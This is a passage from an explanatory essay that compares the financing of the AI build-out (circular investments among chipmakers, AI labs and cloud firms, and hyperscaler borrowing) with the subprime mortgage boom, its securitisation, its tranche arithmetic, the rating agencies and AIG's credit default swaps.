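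*The Housing Boom and Bust* (Kaplan, Mitman and Violante, 2020) tested the idea in a simulated economy where credit and beliefs could be changed separately. Changing credit alone hardly moved house prices. Kaplan and colleagues argue in a plain-language guide that a family that can't get a mortgage usually rents a house of the size it wants. When lenders relax their standards, the family buys a similar house, sometimes the one it was renting, so home ownership rises but the family takes up no more housing than before. Existing owners also had little use for easier credit, because the typical owner owed about 35 per cent of the home's value and could already have borrowed more. Changing beliefs about future prices did produce the boom, and it also made the simulated lenders willing to lend to riskier people.

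The result depends on landlords being willing to sell any number of houses at a price that reflects future rents. Greenwald and Guren (2024), in *Do Credit Conditions Move House Prices?*, tested this assumption using three events that made borrowing easier in some cities than in others, including a 2004 federal decision to exempt national banks from state laws against predatory lending. Prices relative to rents rose at least 3.8 times as much as home ownership did, whereas if landlords sold freely, home ownership would have jumped and prices would have barely moved. In their model, which incorporates this finding, looser lending standards alone explain 32 per cent of the rise in prices relative to rents. Keeping standards tight while leaving optimism and other forces in place would have removed 53 per cent of the rise. Looser standards and lower mortgage rates together explain 70 per cent.

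Those figures seem the best available, but they measure the effect of looser credit, not why lenders loosened it, so optimism could still have come first. *Beliefs, Aggregate Risk, and the U.S. Housing Boom* (Jacobson 2025) models an effect in the other direction, in which looser credit raises prices and people who see the rise become more optimistic about future prices. Both effects probably occurred and reinforced each other. Easy credit can therefore inflate prices even if optimism came first, which is a reason to take seriously the way AI companies finance one another.

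### How AI money comes back as sales

In circular financing, a supplier or customer also invests in the firm it trades with, so the money invested can come back as sales. Nvidia, for example, committed $30 billion to OpenAI in one funding round, according to IDC (2026), and OpenAI needs enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips. When Nvidia promised a larger sum in 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia" (quoted by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz).

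A hypothetical example shows how investing in a customer affects a chipmaker's accounts. The chipmaker sold $30 billion of chips last year, including $2 billion to an AI lab. This year it invests $10 billion in the lab. With that money and $6 billion from its own customers, the lab buys $12 billion of chips and pays $4 billion in salaries. The chipmaker's other customers again buy $28 billion of chips, so it reports sales of $40 billion, a rise of one third. The $10 billion it invested doesn't count as a cost, because the chipmaker now owns shares in the lab.

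The chipmaker gave the lab $10 billion and then received $12 billion from it, so only $2 billion of that money was new. Adding the $28 billion from other customers gives $30 billion, the same as last year's sales. By this count, the chipmaker's own money funded a quarter of its $40 billion in sales, and outside demand has not grown.

The lab's managers could object that their customers' $6 billion paid for chips and the investment paid the salaries. Outside demand would then be $34 billion, or 85 per cent of sales. Both answers are defensible because nobody can say which dollar bought which chip. IDC makes the same point about the actual figures, calling them real but "not cleanly separable from investment activity".

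The sale also supports the chipmaker's share price. If chips cost half their selling price to make, the extra $10 billion of sales adds $5 billion of profit. Investors who pay 25 times profits and expect the sales to continue will value the chipmaker at $125 billion more. It can then raise money cheaply for its next investment. The lab's shares gain too, since a company with so many chips looks more likely to succeed.

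The cash at risk is much smaller. If the lab fails and its shares become worthless, the chipmaker has spent $10 billion on the shares and $6 billion making the chips, and has received $12 billion. The chipmaker loses $4 billion in cash, while its shareholders could lose the whole $125 billion. A mortgage lender has no such profit margin on the house, so when a borrower defaults, much more of the loss is cash.

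Actual deals are harder to untangle than this. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) traces $10 billion that the Japanese investor SoftBank raised by selling bonds and sent to OpenAI on 1 October. OpenAI rents data centres, some from an energy company in SoftBank's group, and pays for Nvidia chips. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations on a site in Ohio, where it will be the only chip supplier. Nvidia had considered a guarantee of $250 billion. Its stakes in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in late January to $93.9 billion in late July.

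Some newer deals reward the customer for buying. Akamai, a cloud company, signed a seven-year contract worth $11.6 billion with Anthropic in September and gave it the right to buy about 5 per cent of Akamai's shares. Anthropic gets about 2 per cent with the contract and roughly 1 per cent more for each further $3 billion it spends. This amounts to a discount paid in shares, which lowers the true price of the computing power, but the contract still adds the full $11.6 billion to Akamai's order book.

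### How much of the investment is circular

On 1 October, economists at the Bank for International Settlements published the first broad count of circular relationships between AI firms (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026, *Circular relationships among AI firms*). They started with 1,246 firms, from chip designers to application makers, combined a database of investments with one of commercial relationships, and checked by hand for gaps. They found 972 investment relationships between AI firms from 2021 to 2025, and counted one as circular if the two firms also traded with each other, in either direction, at any time in those five years. The investor was the supplier in 64 per cent of the circular relationships.

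Deals between AI firms accounted for 55.2 per cent of all the money invested in AI firms and 28.7 per cent of the money AI firms invested. Trade accompanied only 16.1 per cent of these deals by number, but 46.4 per cent by value.

The 55.2 per cent includes investments between AI firms that do no business with each other, so it is larger than the circular share. Multiplying it by 46.4 per cent gives a rough estimate of the circular share, about a quarter of the money invested in AI firms.

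Even a quarter may be too high, because the data don't divide a funding round among its investors. If a chipmaker puts $2 billion into a lab's $40 billion round and also sells the lab chips, the entire $40 billion counts as circular. The definition also covers a firm that invests in 2021 and makes an unrelated sale in 2025. But the data end before 2026, when Nvidia's stakes more than doubled, and they exclude contracts that companies keep secret. The figure also measures investment, so it doesn't show what fraction of a company's sales was paid for with money it had invested in its customers.

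Frost and colleagues think these deals can have sound business reasons. A supplier often knows more about a customer than a bank does. A cloud company can see how heavily a lab uses its machines and how fast that use is growing, long before the lab publishes any accounts, so it may sensibly finance a lab that a bank would turn away. Investing can also help a chipmaker line up buyers before it orders expensive production, and help a lab secure chips when they are scarce.

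The supplier knows the customer best, but it also has the strongest reason to keep a weak customer going, because it books the sale now and any loss comes later. An outside investor can't tell from the deal whether the supplier is backing a strong customer or propping up a weak one. Frost and colleagues also warn, according to Lee, that promises kept off the balance sheet tend to come to light only in a downturn. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, for example, costs it nothing as long as OpenAI pays. The BIS had complained in its June annual report that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly, as Quartz (2026) reported. Nvidia does not publish how much of its revenue comes from customers it has invested in or guaranteed.

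### The telecoms precedent

Suppliers have financed their customers before. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent new telecoms companies money to buy that equipment, a practice known as vendor finance. The lender reported the sale at once, without waiting to be repaid. When investors stopped funding the new companies, many could not repay their loans and stopped ordering equipment. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent, then the largest American equipment maker, refused to lend it more.

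Lucent had promised its customers $8.1 billion in loans, or 24 per cent of its yearly revenue, according to Tunguz. He calculated in 2025 that Nvidia's equivalent was 67 per cent, but nearly all of that was an announced investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since described that sum as a ceiling to approach in stages. Figures for the July 2026 quarter allow a better comparison. Nvidia's sales were $96.2 billion, or about $385 billion at a yearly rate. Its stakes in other companies equal 24 per cent of the yearly figure, coincidentally the same share as Lucent's loans. Adding the whole Ohio guarantee raises the share to 52 per cent.

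These percentages somewhat overstate the similarity. Not every company in which Nvidia owns shares buys its chips, and part of the increase in its stakes may reflect rising share prices. Lucent could at best get its loans back with interest, while Nvidia's shares could become worth many times what it paid. Shares also require no repayment, so Nvidia can wait if a customer struggles. A guarantee has neither advantage. Nvidia would owe the money when OpenAI could not pay, and OpenAI would probably be cutting its chip orders too.

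UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* (October 2025) gives two reasons for calm. Suppliers release much of the money only as customers meet agreed targets, whereas telecoms lenders often made fixed commitments. The largest technology companies also pay for most of their capital spending with their own cash, so the whole chain doesn't depend on outside finance. The first reason still has some force, though it hardly applies to guarantees. The second has weakened a lot in a year, because capital spending now takes up nearly all the cash these companies generate.

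### Customers outside the circle

The strongest difference from the telecoms bust is that the labs have paying customers. Lee reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year at the end of September, after growing 70 per cent in one quarter. Many of the telecoms companies that Lucent financed had little revenue or prospect of it.

Published accounts don't give enough information to calculate how much of AI companies' total revenue comes from outside the circle. Nvidia has not funded most of its customers, and the hyperscalers mainly spend money they earned from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. But some hyperscalers own stakes in labs that rent computers from them, so part of their fast-growing cloud revenue comes from companies they have funded, as part of Nvidia's does. Subscriptions to the labs' products are the revenue most clearly from outside the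 circle, though some subscribers are start-ups spending their investors' cash.

Money from an independent investor such as a pension fund also counts as outside money, since no supplier provided it, but it is not demand for AI. In the worked example, the lab earns $6 billion and spends $16 billion, so the chipmaker's sales depend on somebody covering the $10 billion gap. Independent investors would probably stop funding the lab at about the same time as the suppliers, because the same bad news would frighten both. The gap between what labs earn and spend may therefore matter more than the share of it that suppliers fill.

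In Mian and Sufi's evidence, the warning sign was lending that grew fastest where incomes grew slowest. At the leading AI labs, funding and revenue have grown rapidly together, which looks much healthier than subprime lending did in 2005. The two booms are more alike in what they need to continue. A subprime borrower could not afford the loan for long and relied on a higher house price to refinance it. A lab that loses money relies on new funding from investors who expect it to grow. If those investors lose confidence, the lab can sell shares at a lower price and give up more of the company, an option the homeowner lacked. That makes a sudden failure less likely, as long as someone will still buy the shares.

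Its contracts are less flexible. In July, Oracle had $638 billion of orders still to fulfil, about half of them from OpenAI. Paying for that half evenly over five years would cost OpenAI about $64 billion a year, which is nearly all its current revenue and would leave little for other suppliers or staff. If its revenue quadrupled, the same bill would take less than a quarter of it.

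## How home loans became securities thought to be safe

The subprime borrower with a $190,000 mortgage needed a new loan within two or three years. Lenders usually wanted their money back much sooner, so they sold most subprime mortgages soon after making them and used the proceeds to make more. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission estimated that they made about $600 billion of these loans in 2006, or 23.5 per cent of all mortgages made that year. Most ended up in securities that investors around the world bought because they looked safe.

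### From the borrower to the pool

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Staff Data Projects* trace one such security, a 2006 Citigroup deal called CMLTI 2006-NC2. It held 4,499 mortgages worth about $947 million, all from the California lender New Century. Suppose the $190,000 loan was one of them.

A mortgage broker found the borrower and filled in the application. The broker earned a fee when the lender paid out the loan, and lost nothing if the borrower later defaulted. *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (New Economic Perspectives, 2015), by the former regulator William Black, recounts what industry insiders told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Richard Bitner, who had run a subprime lender, said that 70 per cent of the files brokers submitted contained false information, and that half badly overstated the house's value. Patricia Lindsay, who had worked at New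 Century, said brokers routinely exaggerated incomes because they knew the lender's limit on the ratio of payments to income. If the limit is 40 per cent, writing $6,000 a month on the form instead of $5,000 raises the largest possible loan from $334,000 to about $400,000. Both witnesses had worked for lenders, so they had some reason to blame brokers, and two people's experience can't establish how common false applications were nationally.

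New Century was supposed to catch this, but it made its money by selling loans in bulk for slightly more than it had lent. If a bank paid 2 per cent above the amount of the loan, New Century earned $3,800 on this mortgage within weeks, whatever happened to the borrower afterwards. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that New Century ignored early warnings about the quality of its loans. Buyers had some protection, because a lender typically had to take back a mortgage that defaulted almost at once. A Citigroup manager testified that such defaults nearly tripled in 2006–07 among the loans the bank bought. By then this protection was worth little from New Century, which filed for bankruptcy in April 2007.

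Citigroup bought the loans and moved them into a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one asset and owe the debt on it. The vehicle then issued mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds paid from the monthly payments on a pool of home loans. The contract, reproduced by Law Insider, appointed Wells Fargo as servicer, to collect the loan payments, and Citibank as trustee, to act for the investors. Citigroup earned a fee for arranging and selling the bonds, and the buyers took on the risk of default.

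At each of these sales, the seller knew more about the loans than the buyer did. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) identifies seven such information problems in the chain. Lending standards also fell partly because of the demand for loans to put into pools. *The Role of the Securitization Process in the Expansion of Subprime Credit* (Nadauld and Sherlund, 2009) links 6.7 million subprime loans to the securities that contained them. It finds that securitization, including the way agencies rated the securities, gave banks an incentive to buy loans made to weak borrowers in places where house prices were rising fast.

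Mortgage-backed securities had existed for decades without much trouble. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, accepted only loans that met their standards and guaranteed the investors' payments. A former Salomon Brothers trader told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that buyers of these guaranteed securities asked when they would get their money back, not whether. Subprime loans didn't qualify for the guarantee, so to sell securities backed by them to cautious investors, banks had to create protection using the pool of loans.

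### Slicing three loans

They did so by dividing the pool's payments into tranches, or slices. Senior tranches are paid first, and junior tranches take the first losses. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how this works with an example small enough to check by hand.

Suppose three loans each pay back $1 or nothing, and each has a 10 per cent chance of default, whatever happens to the other two. An issuer pools them and sells three claims of $1 each, called tranches. The junior tranche fails if any loan defaults, the middle tranche if at least two do, and the senior tranche only if all three do.

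- Senior: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.
- Middle: there are three ways for exactly two loans to default, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9. Together they make 2.7 per cent, and adding the 0.1 per cent chance that all three default gives 2.8 per cent.
- Junior: 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271, or 27.1 per cent.

Two of the three claims are now safer than any of the loans behind them, and the senior one is a hundred times safer. The total risk hasn't changed, because the three probabilities of default still add up to 30 per cent, as they did for three loans at 10 per cent each. Tranching concentrates the risk in the junior claim, whose buyers accept it in return for a higher promised payment.

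The middle tranche is harder to sell, because it is neither very safe nor very lucrative. But an issuer can combine the middle tranches of two separate pools and slice them again. The new senior slice fails only if both middle tranches fail, which has a probability of 0.028 × 0.028, or 0.08 per cent. It appears slightly safer than the original senior tranche, although it is made entirely from middle tranches.

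If somebody misjudged the borrowers and each loan has a 20 per cent chance of default, the first senior tranche fails with probability 0.8 per cent, 8 times as often as before. The middle tranche fails 10.4 per cent of the time, so the second senior tranche fails with probability 0.104 × 0.104, or 1.08 per cent, about 14 times as often as before. The second senior tranche looked safer than the first but is now riskier. The first fails only if three loans default, so doubling the default rate multiplies its risk by 2 × 2 × 2. The second fails only if at least four loans default, with at least two in each pool, so its risk is multiplied by nearly 2 × 2 × 2 × 2.

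These figures assume that loans default independently. Suppose instead that there is a four-in-five chance of a normal housing market, in which 5 per cent of loans default, and a one-in-five chance of a slump, in which 30 per cent do. The average default rate is still 10 per cent, but the senior tranche now fails 0.55 per cent of the time, and the second senior slice 0.94 per cent, 12 times as often as when the loans were independent. In the extreme case, where the loans all default together or not at all, every tranche has the same 10 per cent chance of failing, so slicing makes none of them safer.

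| Chance of failure (%) | Loans default 10% of the time, independently | 20%, independently | 10% on average, with a shared slump | 10%, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior tranche | 27.1 | 48.8 | 24.6 | 10 |
| Middle tranche | 2.8 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 10 |
| Senior tranche | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Senior slice of two middle tranches | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 10 |

The junior tranche becomes safer when the same slump affects all the loans, because defaults cluster in some years, leaving more years with none. The risk shifts to investors in the senior tranches, who had paid for safety.

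Subprime loans were very likely to default together. When house prices stopped rising, borrowers who had bought in the same year found it hard to refinance at about the same time. Many of the loans also came from the same few regions.

### What a rating had to get right

Most investors left these calculations to the rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, which grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay. The top grade is triple-A, and BBB− is the lowest that counts as "investment grade". According to Fitch, 0.19 per cent of triple-A corporate bonds have historically defaulted within ten years, while 7.26 per cent of BBB− bonds have. About 60 per cent of structured securities (tranches of pooled debt) were rated triple-A, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of corporate bonds.

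Coval and colleagues tested how fragile such ratings were by simulating 40 pools of 100 loans. Each loan had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and the lender recovered half the money if it did. Defaults were moderately correlated within each pool and, on a generous assumption, independent between pools. The junior tranche of each pool absorbed losses up to 6 per cent of the pool, the middle tranche those from 6 to 12 per cent, and the senior tranche the rest. The loans were just below investment grade, but the senior tranche, 88 per cent of the pool, earned triple-A. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and sliced that pool at the same points, and everything above the bottom 6 per cent earned triple-A.

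Doubling the loans' default rate from 5 to 10 per cent reduced the expected payment on the first-round senior tranches by only 0.01 per cent, though they lost their top rating. The second-round middle tranche fell from triple-A to BBB− when the default rate rose from 5 to 7.5 per cent, and lost half its expected payment at 10 per cent. To rate it correctly, an agency would have had to know the subprime default rate to within a couple of percentage points, and subprime lending on that scale was too new to provide the data.

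The agencies also tended to assume that the good years would continue. In March 2007, when house prices had already been falling for months, an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked Fitch what drove its subprime model. Fitch said the main factors were borrowers' credit scores and house prices rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage every year. It said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and that the damage might reach the AA or triple-A tranches if prices fell by 2 per cent a year.

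The bank that sold the security paid for the rating, so a sceptical agency risked losing business. Structured securities brought in 44 per cent of Moody's revenue in 2006, more than its traditional business of rating company bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, found an email in which an analyst said of one deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The analyst may have been venting, but had just complained that the rating model missed half of the deal's risk.

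Coval and colleagues blame the arithmetic more than bad faith, and they are probably right. Issuers also pay for ratings on ordinary company bonds, which held up far better because a small error in rating a company stays small. But being paid by issuers helps explain why the agencies didn't look harder for errors in their ratings of mortgage securities. Bank regulators made matters worse by letting banks hold only half as much capital (their own money, to absorb losses) against triple-A securities as against other investment-grade ones. This gave banks a good reason to accept the ratings instead of questioning the mortgages behind them.

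Demand for safe assets was very large, and much of it came from foreign investors who wanted something nearly as safe as US government debt that paid a little more. The economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this demand created an "irresistible profit opportunity" for anyone who could bundle risky loans and sell the senior tranches.

### The buyers that Wall Street built

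The tranches rated below triple-A were still hard to sell. Bankers solved the problem with collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which pool tranches of other securities and slice the pool into new tranches, as with the two middle tranches above. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told a conference that, because investors had refused to buy BBB tranches, "we created the investor". Between 2003 and 2007 Wall Street issued nearly $700 billion of CDOs that held mortgage-backed securities, and the agencies rated about 80 per cent of their tranches triple-A.

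The argument for those ratings was that pooling BBB tranches diversified the risk, since if one failed, another probably wouldn't. But the first round of pooling had already provided the benefit of diversification. Each tranche depended on thousands of loans from many places, so one borrower's illness or divorce made no difference to it. About the only thing that could destroy it was a slump affecting thousands of borrowers together, and the same slump would destroy the other BBB tranches too.

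Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO arranged by the Swiss bank UBS, bought part of an A-rated tranche of the Citigroup deal, along with junior tranches of many other mortgage securities. Kleros paid for these by issuing about $1 billion of its own bonds, most of them rated triple-A. At least half of the Kleros tranches rated below triple-A went into other CDOs.

Everybody involved earned fees based on the dollar value of the deals. The CDO's manager, who chose what it bought, earned up to $1 million a year on a $1 billion deal, and a second deal took little extra work. Wing Chau, who ran two CDO management firms, told the Commission that he relied on the rating agencies. The former head of Merrill Lynch's CDO desk said he did not track how the CDOs performed after the bank sold them. His counterpart at Deutsche Bank said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' assumptions were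 right.

The earlier buyers of the riskier tranches, insurance companies and specialist bond insurers, had analysed the mortgages more carefully because they expected to bear the losses. They left because CDO managers were willing to pay more. By the middle of the decade CDOs were buying nearly all the BBB tranches, and much of the demand for the riskier tranches of CDOs came from other CDOs. This resembled circular financing, because much of what looked like outside demand came from the industry itself.

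The banks kept some of the risk themselves. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS held growing amounts of the "super-senior" tranches, the top slices of a CDO, which they considered safer than triple-A. When buyers disappeared in 2007, the banks had to keep even more. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, some banks spent late 2006 and early 2007 selling or hedging their other mortgage holdings while creating the worst CDOs. The Commission also found that many people along the chain understood that the mortgages would not perform as advertised. Foote and colleagues take the banks' losses as a sign that they didn't know the loans were bad. Both can be true of a large bank, because the people who bought the loans were rarely the ones who decided to keep the super-senior tranches.

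The super-senior tranches of CDOs were dangerous because the CDOs were made of such thin tranches. Suppose a CDO is made of middle tranches that absorb losses between 6 and 12 per cent of their pools. If every pool loses 9 per cent, each middle tranche loses half its value, and so does the CDO. The CDO's bottom slices absorb the first 12 points of that 50 per cent loss, and its senior slice bears the other 38, which is 43 per cent of the senior investors' money. If every pool loses 12 per cent, the whole CDO is worthless, including its senior slice, even though the senior tranches of the original pools have lost nothing.

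### AIG and the insurance

A bank that kept super-senior tranches could insure them with credit default swaps. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular premium and the other promises to cover the loss if a borrower or security defaults. The price of these swaps is now a measure of how worried lenders are about Oracle and CoreWeave. Unlike with ordinary insurance, the buyer needn't own the thing insured. Bankers could therefore build "synthetic" CDOs out of swaps, with no mortgages in them, and several investors could lose money on the same bad tranche.

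AIG, a large insurer with a very high credit rating, sold much of this protection through a unit called AIG Financial Products. *The Demise of AIG* reports that the unit's revenue grew from $737 million in 1999 to $3.26 billion in 2005. AIG saw the premiums as nearly free money. *Hank Greenberg Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which defends the chief executive who left in 2005, says the unit considered the risk of loss on super-senior tranches "exceedingly remote". That was about right for its swaps covering company loans, which totaled $250 billion in September 2008 and had no material losses, because company defaults did not all depend on one market.

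AIG sold another $36 billion of mortgage swaps in 2005, even as some of its executives became worried about how much subprime debt the swaps covered, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). One of the CDOs it insured between September 2005 and July 2006 was 93 per cent subprime. AIG cut back its sales in 2006, but the banks kept making CDOs. Gary Gorton, who had designed AIG's model for analysing CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this puzzled him.

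AIG ran into trouble long before it had to pay for many defaults, because its contracts required it to hand over collateral when the insured securities fell in value. Suppose an insurer charges 0.1 per cent a year to cover $10 billion of CDO tranches, earning $10 million a year. If the tranches' market price falls from 100 to 80, the insurer may have to hand over $2 billion, or 200 years of premiums, even though every tranche is still paying in full. Because AIG was so highly rated, it did not have to post collateral at first, which made the contracts look even more profitable. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, AIG later had to post more if the CDOs weakened or if AIG itself did. Its obligations grew as it became less able to meet them.

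The investment bank Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion in collateral from AIG in July 2007. Much of the market for these swaps consisted of intermediaries, and Goldman told a federal inspector that it did not own the CDOs. It had sold protection to clients who did, and had bought matching protection from AIG. Goldman had about $22.1 billion of swaps with AIG and would still have owed its clients if AIG had failed. It was partly protected by collateral from AIG and by insurance against an AIG default that it had bought from other firms. By November 2008, when the Federal Reserve had already stepped in, AIG had posted $37.3 billion in collateral, mostly on swaps covering about $72 billion of CDOs, according to ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral*. AIG's problems went beyond the swaps, because it had also lent out securities belonging to its insurance companies and put the cash into mortgage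 bonds.

### Most of the triple-A securities paid

Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, whereas only six American companies held that rating in early 2010. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which called the rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". CDOs fared worse. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of the 30 triple-A CDO tranches that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007 had dropped to "junk" (below investment grade) by the middle of 2008. An index of BBB subprime tranches from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

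Downgrades are forecasts, though, and those made in the panic were too pessimistic about the top tranches. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) tracked losses through the end of 2013 on mortgage securities without a Fannie or Freddie guarantee. The triple-A securities lost 2.3 per cent on average. Triple-A tranches of subprime pools lost less than other triple-A tranches, and a small share of securities accounted for most of the losses. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of triple-A securities was modest, and they doubt that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis.

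This is unsurprising because each subprime pool was divided into tranches, and the lower ones took losses first. In the Citigroup deal the senior tranches made up about 78 per cent of the pool, so the tranches below them could absorb losses of about 22 per cent. Some of the high interest that subprime borrowers paid also covered losses before any investor lost money. The 22 per cent loss on subprime loans from late 2005 would therefore wipe out nearly everything below triple-A and barely affect the top tranche. In Coval and colleagues' simulation, too, the first-round senior tranches lost almost nothing when defaults doubled.

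Ospina and Uhlig's result therefore doesn't apply to the CDOs, which were built from the part of the pool that was wiped out. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG took their heaviest mortgage losses on CDOs, not on the ordinary triple-A tranches that Ospina and Uhlig studied. Government and central bank support for the housing market after 2008 also improved the average in Ospina and Uhlig's study. The study is still strong evidence against the common belief that the triple-A mortgage securities were worthless.

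Most of these tranches paid, but a loss of 2.3 per cent is large for triple-A debt. At Fitch's historical default rate, and assuming half the money is recovered after a default, the expected loss over ten years would be about 0.1 per cent. This is a little unfair, because it compares the outcome of the worst housing crash since the 1930s with an average over good times and bad. If such a crash had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the expected loss on these tranches was nearer 0.2 per cent, which makes the agencies' mistake look fairly small.

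The larger mistakes concerned the kind of risk investors were taking. Coval and colleagues compare senior tranches to catastrophe bonds, which pay investors unless, say, a hurricane strikes. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on the rest of an investor's wealth, but a senior tranche fails in an economic catastrophe, when the investor's shares have fallen and jobs are scarce. In the example with the shared slump, 98 per cent of the senior tranche's failures occur in the slump. Investors should therefore want more interest on a senior tranche than on a company bond that is equally likely to fail but could do so in any year. They got a little more, but Coval and colleagues calculate that it was not nearly enough. Whether investors get enough interest for this risk is also a question for the tranched bonds that data-centre owners now sell.

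The securities were mispriced in that buyers treated them as risk-free and assumed they could always sell them for about what they had paid. Banks and investment funds relied on this when they pledged the securities as collateral for overnight loans. A pension fund that owned a triple-A tranche outright and held it until 2013 lost $2.30 on every $100. An investment bank with leverage of 30 to 1 had $3.33 of its own money behind the same $100, so even that eventual loss would have taken about 70 per cent of its equity. If the market price fell to $80 in the meantime, the bank's loss would have been six times its equity, years before the borrowers finished paying.

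## How the AI build-out is borrowed for

Few families can buy a house with cash, so the housing boom depended on lenders from the start. The hyperscalers could pay for data centres out of earnings, and mostly did so until 2024.

### From cash to debt

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that the five hyperscalers long owed much less, relative to their assets, than other American companies. According to Furman's figures, their capital spending in 2024 took about half of the cash their businesses generated, and their new borrowing equalled about 9 per cent of that spending.

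In late 2025, capital spending at the major AI companies overtook the cash from their operations, and the companies raised over $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the New York Federal Reserve. Furman puts capital spending slightly lower, at 95 per cent of operating cash over the latest four quarters. New borrowing rose to 32 per cent of capital spending in the year to June 2026, according to the data company FactSet (2026).

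Companies are borrowing heavily even though the cash they generate still roughly covers the spending. If a company generates $100, spends $95 on data centres and borrows about $30, which is FactSet's rate, it has $35 left for dividends, share buybacks, stakes in AI labs and savings. It could cut most of those long before it missed a payment to lenders. Alphabet has already stopped its buybacks, which had been running at over $60 billion a year, and in June it announced a sale of $84.75 billion of new shares.

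Most of the new debt on the companies' own books consists of bonds. Chicago Booth estimates that the hyperscalers issued an average of about $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024, and about $120 billion in 2025. They passed the 2025 total within the first half of 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects more than $305 billion in 2026, or about 8 per cent of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Estimates for the same year differ widely, but all show a steep rise. S&P, the rating agency, found $70 billion of direct debt in 2025 and $115 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*.

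Forecasters underestimated how much the companies would spend and borrow. In December 2025, analysts at Bank of America expected the five companies' capital spending to reach $632 billion in 2029 and calculated that their debt was shrinking relative to their cash flow, according to Fortune (2025). The companies will pass that spending figure this year, three years early. MUFG's *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025), also from December, forecast about $200 billion of corporate debt for data centres worldwide over the four years to 2028. The hyperscalers will have issued about twice that in bonds over 2025 and 2026, though some of the bonds replace old debt.

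The AI build-out will probably need outside money for several years. Morgan Stanley expects the hyperscalers to spend over $1.2 trillion in 2027 and generate only about $1 trillion of cash, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI“资本局”* (2026). Whether lenders will supply the difference is less certain. Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026).

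### Who owes the money

A loan for the AI build-out may be backed by all of Google's profits or only by ageing chips. The amounts below are Chicago Booth's estimates.

| Form of borrowing | Amount | Who owes it | What the lender can claim | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | $520 billion | The hyperscaler | The company's general income and assets | Its shareholders |
| Project and data-centre loans | $250 billion | Often a special purpose vehicle | One site and its tenant's rent | The vehicle's owners |
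| Asset-backed securities | $60 billion | A vehicle that owns a pool of assets | The income from the pool | Holders of the junior tranche |
| Chip-backed loans | $35 billion | A neocloud | The chips, and usually a customer's contract | The neocloud's shareholders |

Chicago Booth adds about $200 billion of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds that aren't traded on a public market. These funds also lend against sites and chips, so the categories may overlap. If they don't, the total is a little under $1.1 trillion, or about 3.5 per cent of American GDP. By Furman's figures, American households owed about 98 per cent of GDP at the peak in 2008, mostly on mortgages.

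Hyperscaler bonds are the largest category and the safest. Bondholders have a claim on the whole company rather than on a particular building, so revenue from Google's search ads can repay a bond that paid for an idle data centre. FactSet calculates that four of the five companies owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and the cost of ageing equipment.

Oracle is the exception. In July S&P cut its rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, citing its rising capital spending, negative cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Oracle is also paying for some of its building with customers' advance payments, which came to $4.6 billion in one quarter, according to Wallstreetcn. It has to record interest on them because it will deliver the service more than a year later.

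### Meta's Hyperion site

Technology companies can also have another entity borrow for them. In the usual arrangement, described in BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), investors set up a special purpose vehicle that borrows to build a data centre. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, leases the data centre and often adds guarantees. Its rent repays the lenders. Bankers told Insurance Journal (2026) that this was becoming the standard way to finance AI data centres.

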